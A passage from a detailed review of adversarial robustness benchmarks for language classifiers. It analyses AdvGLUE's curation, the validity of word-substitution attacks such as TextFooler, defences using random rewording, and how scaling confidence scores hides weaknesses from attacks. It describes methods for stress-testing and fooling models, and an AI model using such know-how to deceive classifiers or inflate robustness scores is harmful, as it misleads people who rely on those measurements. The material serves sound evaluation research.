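| Misleading answers | AdvSQuAD | 57 | No |

So 1,760 items, or 35% of the test set, skipped the curation AdvGLUE is known for. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a distraction can't change the right answer and that the human-written items already had reliable labels. That is plausible for most of them, but only earlier teams had checked the human-written items, and no one had checked the distractions.

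The tasks also differ greatly in size. MNLI has 1,864 items, SST-2 1,420, QNLI 968, QQP 422 and RTE 304. Many items share an original with other items. In SST-2, more than 1,200 altered items come from 872 sentences, so a model that struggles with one sentence may get several items wrong.

### The filters

An altered text from the word-level attacks or the sentence-rewriting methods had to pass four filters:

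1. *Transfer.* The attack ran against one of three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa (a stronger model that resembles BERT but had more training), and an ensemble of several RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues kept the text only if it also fooled the other two surrogates.
2. *Size of the edit.* They discarded word-level alterations that changed more than 15% of the words. For rewritten sentences, they kept those that an automatic similarity measure, BERTScore, rated closest to the originals.
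3. *Agreement.* Five crowd workers labelled the text, and at least four had to choose the same label.
4. *Label.* The label they chose had to match the original one.

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and had to get at least 85% of a practice batch right. Of the 100 who tried each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

TextFooler's results on SST-2 show how much the filters remove. TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 95.38% of the sentences that they had classified correctly. After curation, the success rate was 8.97%. The paper's appendix breaks the loss down by filter, here for every 100 successful alterations:

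| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three surrogates | 63.56 | 36.44 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 11.06 | 25.38 |
| Fewer than four of five annotators agreed | 10.56 | 14.82 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 5.43 | 9.39 |

Multiplying 95.38% by the 9.39% that survived gives 8.96%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

The paper's printed formula for the success rate can't be taken literally. For each item, it divides 1 or 0, for whether the altered text fools the model, by 1 or 0, for whether the model got the original right, and then adds up the results. Any item the model originally got wrong would require division by zero, and the other fractions would add up to a count rather than a rate. The percentages make sense only under the usual definition, which is the number of correct answers flipped by the altered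 texts divided by the total number of originally correct answers. The curated success rate has the same denominator, but its numerator counts only the flips whose altered texts passed every filter.

Wang and colleagues kept the test set hidden so that developers could not train on it or adjust their models to it. A developer uploaded a model to a website, CodaLab, which ran it on the hidden items and returned a score with a breakdown by type of attack. For practice, the team published a development set of 738 items, made from a separate tenth of the original texts and a tenth of the human-written examples. The AdvGLUE team made the test set public, with full annotations, on 25 January 2024. Researchers still use the items, and *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for large language models, includes 576 of them.

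### Are 90% of adversarial examples invalid?

According to the abstract of the AdvGLUE paper, around 90% of automatically generated examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. Microsoft Research's announcement of the benchmark, *You get what you measure*, repeats the figure. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a case study on Tibetan script, cites it to argue that human annotation is indispensable.

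The paper's own data do not support the claim. The 90% figure covers every text that any of the four filters removed, and most of those texts never reached a human annotator. According to the body of the paper, poor transfer and excessive edits removed 60–80% of the examples. According to the appendix, the figure for the word-level attacks is at the top of that range or slightly above it. The next table shows averages across the five word-level attacks. All columns but the last are percentages of the successful alterations.

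| Task | Poor transfer | Too many edits | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, as a share of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 68% |
| Average | 54.6 | 25.9 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 63% |

People therefore rejected about 12 of every 100 alterations, or 63% of the 19 or so they saw. Too few annotators agreed on a label for about 8 of the 12, and for the other 4 or 5 they agreed on a label that differed from the original.

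A text that fails to transfer can still be valid. If another model classifies it correctly, it has probably kept its label. A text can also exceed the 15% limit and keep its meaning. TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% of the words when attacking BERT on film-review sentences, so the limit excludes many of its ordinary results.

Neither 12% nor 63% is a good estimate of how many alterations are invalid. The 12% figure is too low because nobody checked the 81% of texts that the automatic filters removed, and some of those must have been invalid. The 63% figure covers only the texts that passed the filters, which are not a typical sample. An edit that changes the right answer should change every competent model's answer, so keeping only texts that fool all three surrogates raises the share of invalid ones. The limit on changed words lowers it, because heavily edited texts are more likely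 to have lost their meaning. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The test would also have rejected some unaltered texts. When the qualified workers labelled 100 ordinary items from each task, their majority vote matched the official label on 95% of SST-2 items but only 85% of MNLI items. An item would have failed if the majority chose the wrong label, or if too small a majority chose the right one. Part of the 71% rejection rate on MNLI probably reflects how hard entailment is to label.

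Based on the published figures, TextFooler's rate of valid successes on SST-2 could be anywhere from 9% to 80%. Out of 100 sentences that a surrogate first classified correctly, TextFooler fooled it on about 95. Nine of the altered texts passed every filter, people rejected 15, and nobody checked the other 71. If the unchecked texts were valid as often as the checked ones, the rate would be about 35%. That would still be a serious weakness in the surrogates, but a much smaller one than a 95% rate would be.

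The rejection rate also depends on the attack. Averaged over the five tasks, people rejected 37% of the TextBugger texts that reached them, compared with 66–70% for the other four word-level attacks. Readers can still understand a misspelling such as "hu ge" for "huge", but a wrong synonym changes the meaning of the sentence. As a result, TextBugger supplied more items than any other word-level attack. The three attacks that substitute words, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO, account for only a quarter of the test set. A good AdvGLUE score therefore reflects tolerance of misspellings and distractions at least as much as a grasp of synonyms.

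Even after the correction from 90% to 63%, the data support the main argument for human checking. These texts had already passed the attacks' own constraints and a limit on edits, but human readers still rejected most of them. A benchmark made from the unchecked output would have marked many reasonable answers wrong.

### What the human check lets through

The annotators checked labels, so the items that passed should keep their original labels, but their meaning may have changed. The first SST-2 item in Wang and colleagues' development set describes a film as "an uneven treat that bores fun at the democratic exercise", where the original presumably had "pokes fun". The review is still positive, but "bores fun" is meaningless. A model that misclassifies it has failed to handle a garbled sentence, which is a different weakness from failing to recognise a synonym.

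Some of the paper's own sample items have doubtful labels. In one from QQP, SememePSO changed a question about which strangers have "influenced" your life the most to one about which have "infected" it. The new question is still labeled equivalent to one about influence, and a model that answers otherwise is marked wrong. In another, the original pair asked whether someone can learn mixed martial arts at 26 and at 24, and the correct answer was "not equivalent". A paraphrasing attack turned the first question into "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both now concern the same age. The label didn't change, so a model is marked wrong for answering that the questions match. Two examples are too few to show how common such errors are, but they show that a vote of at least four out of five doesn't eliminate them.

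Wang and colleagues offer two statistics to show quality, but both are weaker evidence than they appear. The first is Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Curation raised it from 0.26 to 0.52 for SST-2 and from 0.11 to 0.44 for QNLI. Some rise was inevitable, because curation removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. The low values before curation are more informative, since they suggest that the raw output often confused readers.

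The second statistic is human accuracy on the curated items, which averaged between 85% and 92% depending on the task. Wang and colleagues calculated it by picking one of the five annotators at random and comparing that person's label with the majority label. An item was included only if at least four of the five agreed, so the selection rule alone guaranteed an expected accuracy of at least 80%. A fair comparison with models would need new annotators who had no part in choosing the items.

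### The results in 2021

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on the ordinary GLUE training data and tested them on both benchmarks. Six were the large versions of standard models of the period. The other four used training methods intended to make BERT or RoBERTa more robust.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
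| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 |

At the time, these results were strong evidence that a high GLUE score was a poor predictor of how a model would handle difficult or altered text. ELECTRA had the best GLUE average of the ten models but came eighth on AdvGLUE. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because all ten models are fine-tuned classifiers from 2021 or earlier.

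Most AdvGLUE items are in the test set because they had already fooled three surrogate models, two versions of RoBERTa and one BERT. The tested BERT and RoBERTa came from separate training runs but closely resembled these surrogates. BERT's 52-point drop from 86 therefore doesn't measure the share of its correct answers that attacks would flip on a random sample of texts. This selection also helps explain why BERT scored below random guessing on every task, including 33% on SST-2, where guessing would get about 50%.

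ELECTRA scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, but only 23.03% on RTE, which has two possible answers. Reversing its RTE answers alone would raise that score to 76.97%, close to DeBERTa's 78.95%, and raise its average across tasks from 41.69 to about 52.5. Its MNLI scores of 14.62% and 20.22% are also far below the one in three expected from guessing. ELECTRA may have had a severe weakness on entailment, but a mix-up in how the labels were numbered would produce the same pattern, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which it was. The cause matters because Wang and colleagues use ELECTRA's low score as their main evidence that the items expose weaknesses shared by models unlike the surrogates.

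The robust training methods helped little. FreeLB, which disturbs the word vectors during training in the direction that most increases the model's error, barely changed RoBERTa's average. InfoBERT, based on information theory, lowered it by about four points. SMART, which penalises a model when small disturbances change its output, lowered BERT's average by 3.4 points and raised RoBERTa's by 3.5.

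Even SMART's gain on RoBERTa is doubtful. The AdvGLUE score is a plain average of five task scores, so each of the 304 RTE items counts about six times as much as one of the 1,864 MNLI items. With SMART, RoBERTa's score on RTE rose from 45.39% to 70.39%, which by itself adds five points to the average. Its score fell from 58.52% to 50.92% on SST-2, and also fell on MNLI and, very slightly, on QNLI. With different task weights, SMART could have scored below ordinary fine-tuning.

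### Difficult questions and altered ones

Wang and colleagues also published accuracy by type of item, averaged over the tasks that include each type. Four models show the range:

| Type | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with FreeLB | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (TextBugger) | 32.0% | 57.2% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Knowledge-base substitutes (SememePSO) | 45.9% | 49.8% | 51.2% | 65.3% |
| Embedding substitutes (TextFooler) | 42.0% | 56.5% | 52.0% | 65.1% |
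| Combined word changes (CompAttack) | 33.9% | 55.9% | 52.2% | 62.5% |
| Context substitutes (BERT-Attack) | 45.2% | 60.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% |
| Rewritten sentences | 44.9% | 50.5% | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Added distractions | 24.2% | 41.9% | 37.7% | 47.2% |
| CheckList | 16.3% | 37.8% | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| StressTest, numerical | 23.2% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 52.1% |
| ANLI | 13.5% | 16.6% | 29.0% | 22.8% |
| AdvSQuAD | 10.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 54.4% |

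Models generally did worst on the human-written items, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to these. "Vulnerable" is misleading here. If a model classifies a review correctly and then fails when one word changes, the change must have caused the failure. But an ANLI question has no easier original that the model got right, so a wrong answer may only mean that the question was too hard.

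For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage and a target label, and asked them to write a statement that had that label but fooled a model. There were three rounds, the first against BERT and the next two against increasingly well-trained groups of RoBERTa models. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in the later ones. Other people then checked the statements that fooled the model, and the test sets contain only those that passed.

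Many of the statements require knowledge or reasoning that the ordinary training data doesn't teach well. In a sample of 1,500 items, Nie and colleagues found that 58% required reasoning or outside facts and 27% required working with numbers or quantities. One AdvGLUE item from this source describes a Slovakian model who has twice appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and asks whether it follows that she lives in Italy. The right answer is "neither", but the surrogates answered that the text contradicts it, a mistake in reasoning about evidence that was unrelated to any change of wording.

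Mislabelled items explain little of the low scores. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a specialist examine all 3,200 development items by hand, and the specialist disagreed with only 2–3% of the labels. A few labels, however, become wrong as time passes. For example, the statement that the film *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old was true in 2019, counting from the 1978 original and the 2004 remake. A model that takes a later date as the present should reject the statement, but would be marked wrong for doing so.

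Training on similar questions raises scores a good deal. RoBERTa scored 31.1% on ANLI's own test sets after training on two ordinary entailment datasets, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI's training data and a fact-checking dataset, it scored 53.7%. The model had learned to answer this kind of question better, but the improvement isn't evidence that its earlier answers had become harder to flip by rewording.

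There is still a reasonable case for including such items. Automatic attacks cover a narrow range of difficulties, and someone deciding whether to rely on a model may want to know that it can't handle negation or simple arithmetic. The human-written items also make up only 15% of the test set. A rough calculation from the published breakdown suggests that leaving them out would raise the averages of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa by only two or three points each, so they explain little of the gap between GLUE and AdvGLUE.

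The mix of items can matter more when two models have close averages. RoBERTa scored 50.21 with ordinary training and 50.47 with FreeLB, which looks like no change. But FreeLB made it 4 to 8 points worse on four of the five kinds of word-level alteration, and much better on CheckList, ANLI and AdvSQuAD. The AdvSQuAD gain is based on only 57 items, but the CheckList gain is 29 points across 303 items. FreeLB was supposed to protect the model against small changes to its input, and on the word-level items it mostly failed. The average hides this because the model also improved on some difficult questions that nobody had altered.

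## The case that the scores understate robustness

Wang and colleagues removed bad texts from AdvGLUE after the attacks had finished. Morris and colleagues instead tightened TextFooler's rules so that it would produce fewer bad texts, and its success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews fell from 93.2% to 5.3%.

On this view, a high success rate mainly reflects how loose an attack's constraints are. TextFooler stops as soon as a text that meets its constraints fools the model, so any gap in the constraints makes it easier to succeed. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is a fair reading of the new words, but the attack counted this as an error. If most successes are like this one, BERT is much more robust than its published scores suggest.

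### Separating the search from the constraints

Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a goal, such as getting any wrong label, a set of constraints on the altered text, and a method of searching for a text that meets both. A new attack can beat an old one because it searches better or because its constraints are looser, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat GeneticAttack, but TextFooler accepted replacement words with a cosine similarity to the original as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75.

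To find out which difference mattered, Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints, against BERT on single sentences from film reviews (the MR dataset):

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | GeneticAttack's genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 27 |
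| Stricter | GeneticAttack's genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 4,432 |

GeneticAttack's search had the higher success rate in both comparisons, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from its looser constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison, using ten search settings and three sources of candidate words. On the entailment dataset SNLI, the searches' success rates against BERT ranged from 18% to 21% when the candidates came from an embedding and needed a word similarity of at least 0.9. With candidates from the HowNet database and no minimum word similarity, the rates ranged from 68% to 89%. When the embedding supplied the candidates, replacing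 words in random order worked almost as well as the best search, presumably because so few candidates passed the filter.

The search method matters more when the attack has many candidates to choose from. On MR with HowNet's candidates, the attack's success rate ranged from 48.8% with random order to 82.4% with particle swarm. Zang's team had also found that both the search method and the candidate list affect the success rate.

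### How people rated the altered texts

For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 altered texts that had fooled the model. Ten crowd workers saw each one beside its original, with the differences highlighted, and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark.

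TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", with 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp. GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. These results look much worse than the similarity scores of 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 that Jin and colleagues obtained. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording of the question, because people tend to call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when the few that differ reverse the meaning.

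LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, also found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "a" came before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the 3,115 altered texts.

In another test, judges saw original and altered MR sentences in random order and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered sentences for originals, so the edits were often not obvious to someone who couldn't see the original.

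### Gaps in TextFooler's constraints

TextFooler's rules were weaker in practice than its paper suggests. TextAttack's developers confirm in the library's source code that the real minimum for word similarity is 0.5, not the paper's 0.7. The part-of-speech rule lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which helps explain errors such as "is motorcycle" for "is biking". TextAttack's version of TextFooler also skips the sentence-similarity check for texts shorter than 15 words. The average SNLI text has 8 words, so many SNLI texts are never checked this way.

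Longer texts can drift in meaning because TextFooler's code never compares a new version with the original. Hauser and colleagues measured the effect on AG News articles and on Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. When they kept the thresholds but compared every version with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. Removing the sentence check from the original code raised the success rate by less than four points on either dataset, so the check was barely restricting the attack.

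The sentence encoder makes mistakes too. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives a case in which "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gave the pair a similarity score of 0.93. The entailment model correctly switched its answer to "contradiction", so only the encoder was wrong.

Morris then tested whether the encoder could tell synonyms from antonyms. He replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in each of 1,000 SNLI sentences, using synonyms in some versions and antonyms in others. A randomly chosen synonym version got a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen antonym version only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

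Morris concluded overall that most successful attacks expose real faults in the target model, because he found antonym swaps that the encoder would accept less than half as often as synonym swaps that fooled the target. But this comparison shows how easily a deliberate search can fool the encoder, not what share of ordinary successful attacks are invalid. He also cites human studies in which texts kept their meaning about 65% of the time, but that figure appears to be TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 divided by 5, which is not a share of texts. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, later judged the usual constraints "highly insufficient" for detecting invalid texts.

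### The stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler, TFAdjusted, by setting its thresholds to match human ratings. They first showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping one for the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers by the words' cosine similarity and chose 0.90 as the minimum. Keeping that minimum, they generated texts at sentence-similarity minimums from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts at every level. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning.

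The 0.98 threshold applies to a different sentence encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, so it can't be compared directly with TextFooler's original threshold. The stricter attack also rejects any replacement that adds an error detected by LanguageTool.

The table gives success rates against BERT, including what happened when the researchers removed one of the three constraints at a time:

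| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version | No word minimum | No sentence minimum | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The TextFooler figures for the three review datasets match those of Jin and colleagues to the decimal, so they probably don't come from a new run. The researchers' own run on MR with TextFooler's constraints gave 91.1%. The difference between that and the MR figure from Jin and colleagues is small compared with the fall to 10.6%.

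The stricter attack produced better texts, with average ratings for preserved meaning of 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. Judges could pick out the altered MR sentences only 58.8% of the time. If we assume the clean accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured, BERT's robust accuracy is about 78% on IMDB and 92% on Yelp under the stricter attack, compared with 13.6% and 6.6% under the original.

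Most of the fall came from the minimum on word similarity. Without it, the attack did slightly better on IMDB than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence similarity minimum of 0.98 still applied. This is probably because IMDB reviews are long and, as Morris points out, a single swap lowers a longer text's similarity score less. A sentence threshold that is strict for a one-line review can therefore have almost no effect on a full-page one.

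The study also casts doubt on the gains that Jin and colleagues reported from training on altered texts. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler texts to BERT's training data for MR and, in a separate test, 825 texts from the stricter version. Averaged over five training runs with different random seeds, neither set significantly changed the model's robustness. Results varied considerably between runs, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the earlier team may have trained one model on each set and seen an improvement by chance.

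### Estimating the share of valid successes

Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge single substitutions instead of whole texts. They took 100 substitutions from each of four attacks on BERT and showed each one with a little of the surrounding text. Five workers rated whether the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

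| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 | Estimated share of successful attacks that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

Workers rated the substitutions from PWWS 3.83 on average when they saw only the two words, but 2.70 when they saw them in context, which suggests that many were synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. BAE did worst of the four attacks, despite having the strictest sentence-similarity threshold.

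The last column is the source of the claim that 96–99% of successful attacks are invalid. Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. Let q be the chance that one substitution is valid, and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. If the substitutions in a text are independent, the chance that all i of them are valid is q multiplied by itself i times. Averaging over the attacks gives:

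share valid = p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

Take TextFooler's q of 0.24 and ten invented successes, of which two change one word, three change two words and five change four words:

- one word: 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048
- two words: 0.3 × 0.24² = 0.017
- four words: 0.5 × 0.24⁴ = 0.002

The total is 0.067, so about 7% of the successes would be valid. One-word changes make up only a fifth of all successes but more than two thirds of the valid ones.

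The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often an attack succeeds by changing just one word, which varies with the length of the text. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17.0% of TextFooler's successes against BERT on AG News changed a single word, compared with 49.2% on MR. If q were also 0.24 on MR, the one-word changes would make about 12% of the successes valid, and the longer edits could add at most three percentage points. So even by this method, the 96% figure for TextFooler doesn't apply to short reviews.

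Treating each substitution's validity as independent of the others is a strong assumption. Suppose every altered text has four substitutions and 24% of all substitutions are valid. Only 0.3% of the texts are fully valid if validity is independent, but 24% are fully valid if the valid substitutions all fall in the same texts.

Hauser and colleagues accept that substitutions in a text affect each other, but argue that their estimate is probably too high. Most of the attacks choose the mildest option for the last replacement, so the earlier ones tend to be worse than average. They also expect readers to be less forgiving of several changes at once. The argument about the last replacement works for texts with several changes. If the last replacement has a 40% chance of being valid and the one before it 8%, both are valid 3.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% if each had the average chance of 24%.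 But in a one-word edit, the only replacement is also the last, so its chance of being valid should be above average. Since one-word edits account for much of the total, the estimate could be too low.

Ratings of whole texts avoid the assumption. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had five fluent English speakers compare TextFooler's texts with the originals, using 100 pairs for each of four datasets. The paper's published rates imply that the raters accepted 8% of the successful texts on Yelp, 27% and 39% on two sets of tweets, and 43% on MR.

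These shares are higher than the 4% estimate, but the test was easier to pass. Herel and colleagues asked whether the texts had a "similar meaning", told raters to ignore typos and grammar, and set the pass mark at the midpoint of a four-point scale. They also attacked a different model, RoBERTa. On Yelp, which both teams used, their share was 8%, fairly close to 4%, so the 4% estimate may be roughly right for reviews of a paragraph or more, but it looks much too low for short texts.

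Hauser and colleagues asked whether the altered texts kept their meaning, which is a stricter test than whether they kept their label. A text can therefore be invalid by their standard even when BERT's new answer is wrong. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators still recovered the original sentiment from about four fifths of TextFooler's altered reviews. The 96–99% figure is evidence against the claim that these attacks use synonyms, but it is not the share of BERT's apparent errors that were correct answers.

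BERT might still fail on other valid rewordings of the same item, because TextFooler returns one text and stops, whether or not a better one exists. Rerunning the attack under tighter constraints is more informative, and Hauser and colleagues also did this. With minimum similarity scores of 0.7 for words and 0.9 for sentences, always measured against the original text, TextFooler succeeded 11.6% of the time on AG News and 25.2% on Yelp. Raising the word minimum to 0.8 reduced these rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. Both settings are looser than those of the stricter TextFooler, yet the success rates are far below the original 85–90%.

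### A defence that replaces words at random

Hauser and colleagues also argue that many of the failures are easy to prevent. The attacks tend to choose replacements that BERT rarely saw in training. On AG News, the words TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and the replacements appeared a median of 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19.

The defence has two steps. During training, it adds copies of the texts in which 40% of the words are replaced with their neighbours in an embedding, starting with the words that most affect the model's output. To classify a text, it makes eight versions, each with 40% of the words replaced at random, and adds up the model's outputs for them. Neither step replaces stop words.

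The extra training reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Adding the random versions reduced the rates to 3.9% and 4.4%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The defence also kept the success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack below 5%, but only after the researchers required a minimum word similarity of 0.5 in those attacks. That requirement alone had cut BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News from 79.4% to 20.7%.

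The random versions probably help because few of a text's possible rewordings fool the model. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found this for BERT on IMDB reviews. An attack could find a permitted rewording that fooled BERT for 89.9% of the reviews, yet BERT had more than a 90% chance of withstanding a random rewording for 90.66% of the reviews. Changing some words at random therefore tends to move an altered text away from the unusual combination that fooled the model.

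Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks on the model without the random-versions step, then applied that step to the finished texts. The figures below 5% therefore don't show how the defence would do against an attacker who knew about it. They expect that the whole system would still be hard to attack, but they didn't test it.

### The failures that remain

Strict thresholds remove good substitutions along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues make this objection to the stricter version of TextFooler. Its thresholds are set where people agree on average, but workers also accepted some substitutions with lower similarity scores. Morris and colleagues published ten randomly chosen MR reviews, which include an example of each kind of removal. In one, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the point, and the stricter version rightly rejected the change. But the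 stricter version also found no successful attack on a lukewarm review whose classification TextFooler had flipped by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", an edit many readers would accept.

A better sentence encoder might keep more of the good substitutions. Existing encoders often score opposites as similar, for the same reason that ordinary word embeddings do. Herel and colleagues built an encoder by averaging the vectors from seven small classifiers, each trained on texts that people had labelled. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity score of 0.90, while the new encoder gave them 0.63.

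The next table shows how often each attack on RoBERTa succeeded with a text that the human raters accepted:

| Dataset | TextFooler, Universal Sentence Encoder | TextFooler, new encoder | Stricter TextFooler, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 20.4% | 30.7% | 9.1% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 27.0% | 45.9% | 9.8% |
| MR | 41.5% | 61.4% | 11.8% |
| Yelp | 7.2% | 36.7% | 4.5% |

With the new encoder, loosening the other constraints raised human-approved success on MR from 11.8% to 61.4%. The stricter attack had missed most of the failures these raters would have counted. The true rate of meaning-preserving failures is probably lower than 61%, because the test was lenient. The new encoder may also follow sentiment more closely than meaning, since it rated "This movie is so tasty" 0.95 similar to "This movie is so good". Some of its training data came from film and Yelp reviews,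 so it might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Even the lower figures show a real weakness. On Yelp, an attack success rate of 5.3% would raise BERT's error rate from 3% to about 8%. On MR, a rate of 10.6% would raise it from 14% to about 23%. The change from "film" to "films" that flipped a prediction came from the stricter TextFooler, and it didn't alter the review's sentiment.

Even a one-word edit can be unfair. Xu and colleagues built an attack that changes only one word and succeeds against BERT on 93.5% of MR sentences, but it chooses words that flip the classifier's prediction, whether or not they are synonyms of the original. In their news classification example, inserting "online" often changed the predicted label from business to technology, and the word is reasonable evidence of a technology story.

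More recent work on large language models tries to allow freer rewording while checking strictly that the meaning is preserved. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to reword a whole question and a stronger one to check the result. The checker must confirm that each version implies the other, that the rewording adds and omits nothing essential, and that the meaning and the correct answer stay the same. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" can become "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" Changing the equation to 24 = 3p isn't allowed, although a similarity score might rate that version as closer to the original.

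Liang and colleagues started with 347 multiple-choice questions that all their target models answered correctly. They found rewordings that drew wrong answers from several models, and almost all of these rewordings kept the original meaning. The targets included GPT-4o-Mini and small Llama and Qwen models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Word swaps remain a poor way to run such a test. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that synonym substitution still produces unnatural questions, even when it is constrained to preserve meaning.

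## The case that the scores overstate robustness

An attack can fail because the model has no weakness to find or because the search missed one, and the score is the same in both cases. Missed weaknesses can make a model look far more robust than it is. In one experiment, a change to how a classifier reports its confidence tripled its measured robust accuracy without changing any of its answers.

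### How high confidence misleads an attack

Most word-substitution attacks use small changes in the model's probabilities to rank words and choose replacements. If the probabilities stop changing, the attack loses this guidance and is much less likely to find texts that would fool the model, even though such texts still exist.

A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels, only the gap between the scores matters:

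probability of the leading label = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Suppose a classifier labels a review "negative" with a gap of 4, which gives a probability of 0.982. Deleting the word "dreary" lowers the gap to 3 and the probability to 0.953, so the attacker learns that "dreary" matters.

Multiplying all the classifier's raw scores by ten leaves the highest-scoring label the same for every text, so no answer changes. But the two gaps grow to 40 and 30, and the probabilities fall short of 1 by about 4 × 10^−18 and 9 × 10^−14. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent differences that small next to 1, so both probabilities round to exactly 1 and deleting "dreary" seems to have no effect.

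Multiplying the scores by ten keeps the reported probability at exactly 1 until the original confidence drops below roughly 85%. An attack that needs three replacements, each lowering the original confidence by a few percentage points, can't detect that the first one helps. An attack can still succeed if a single replacement flips the answer.

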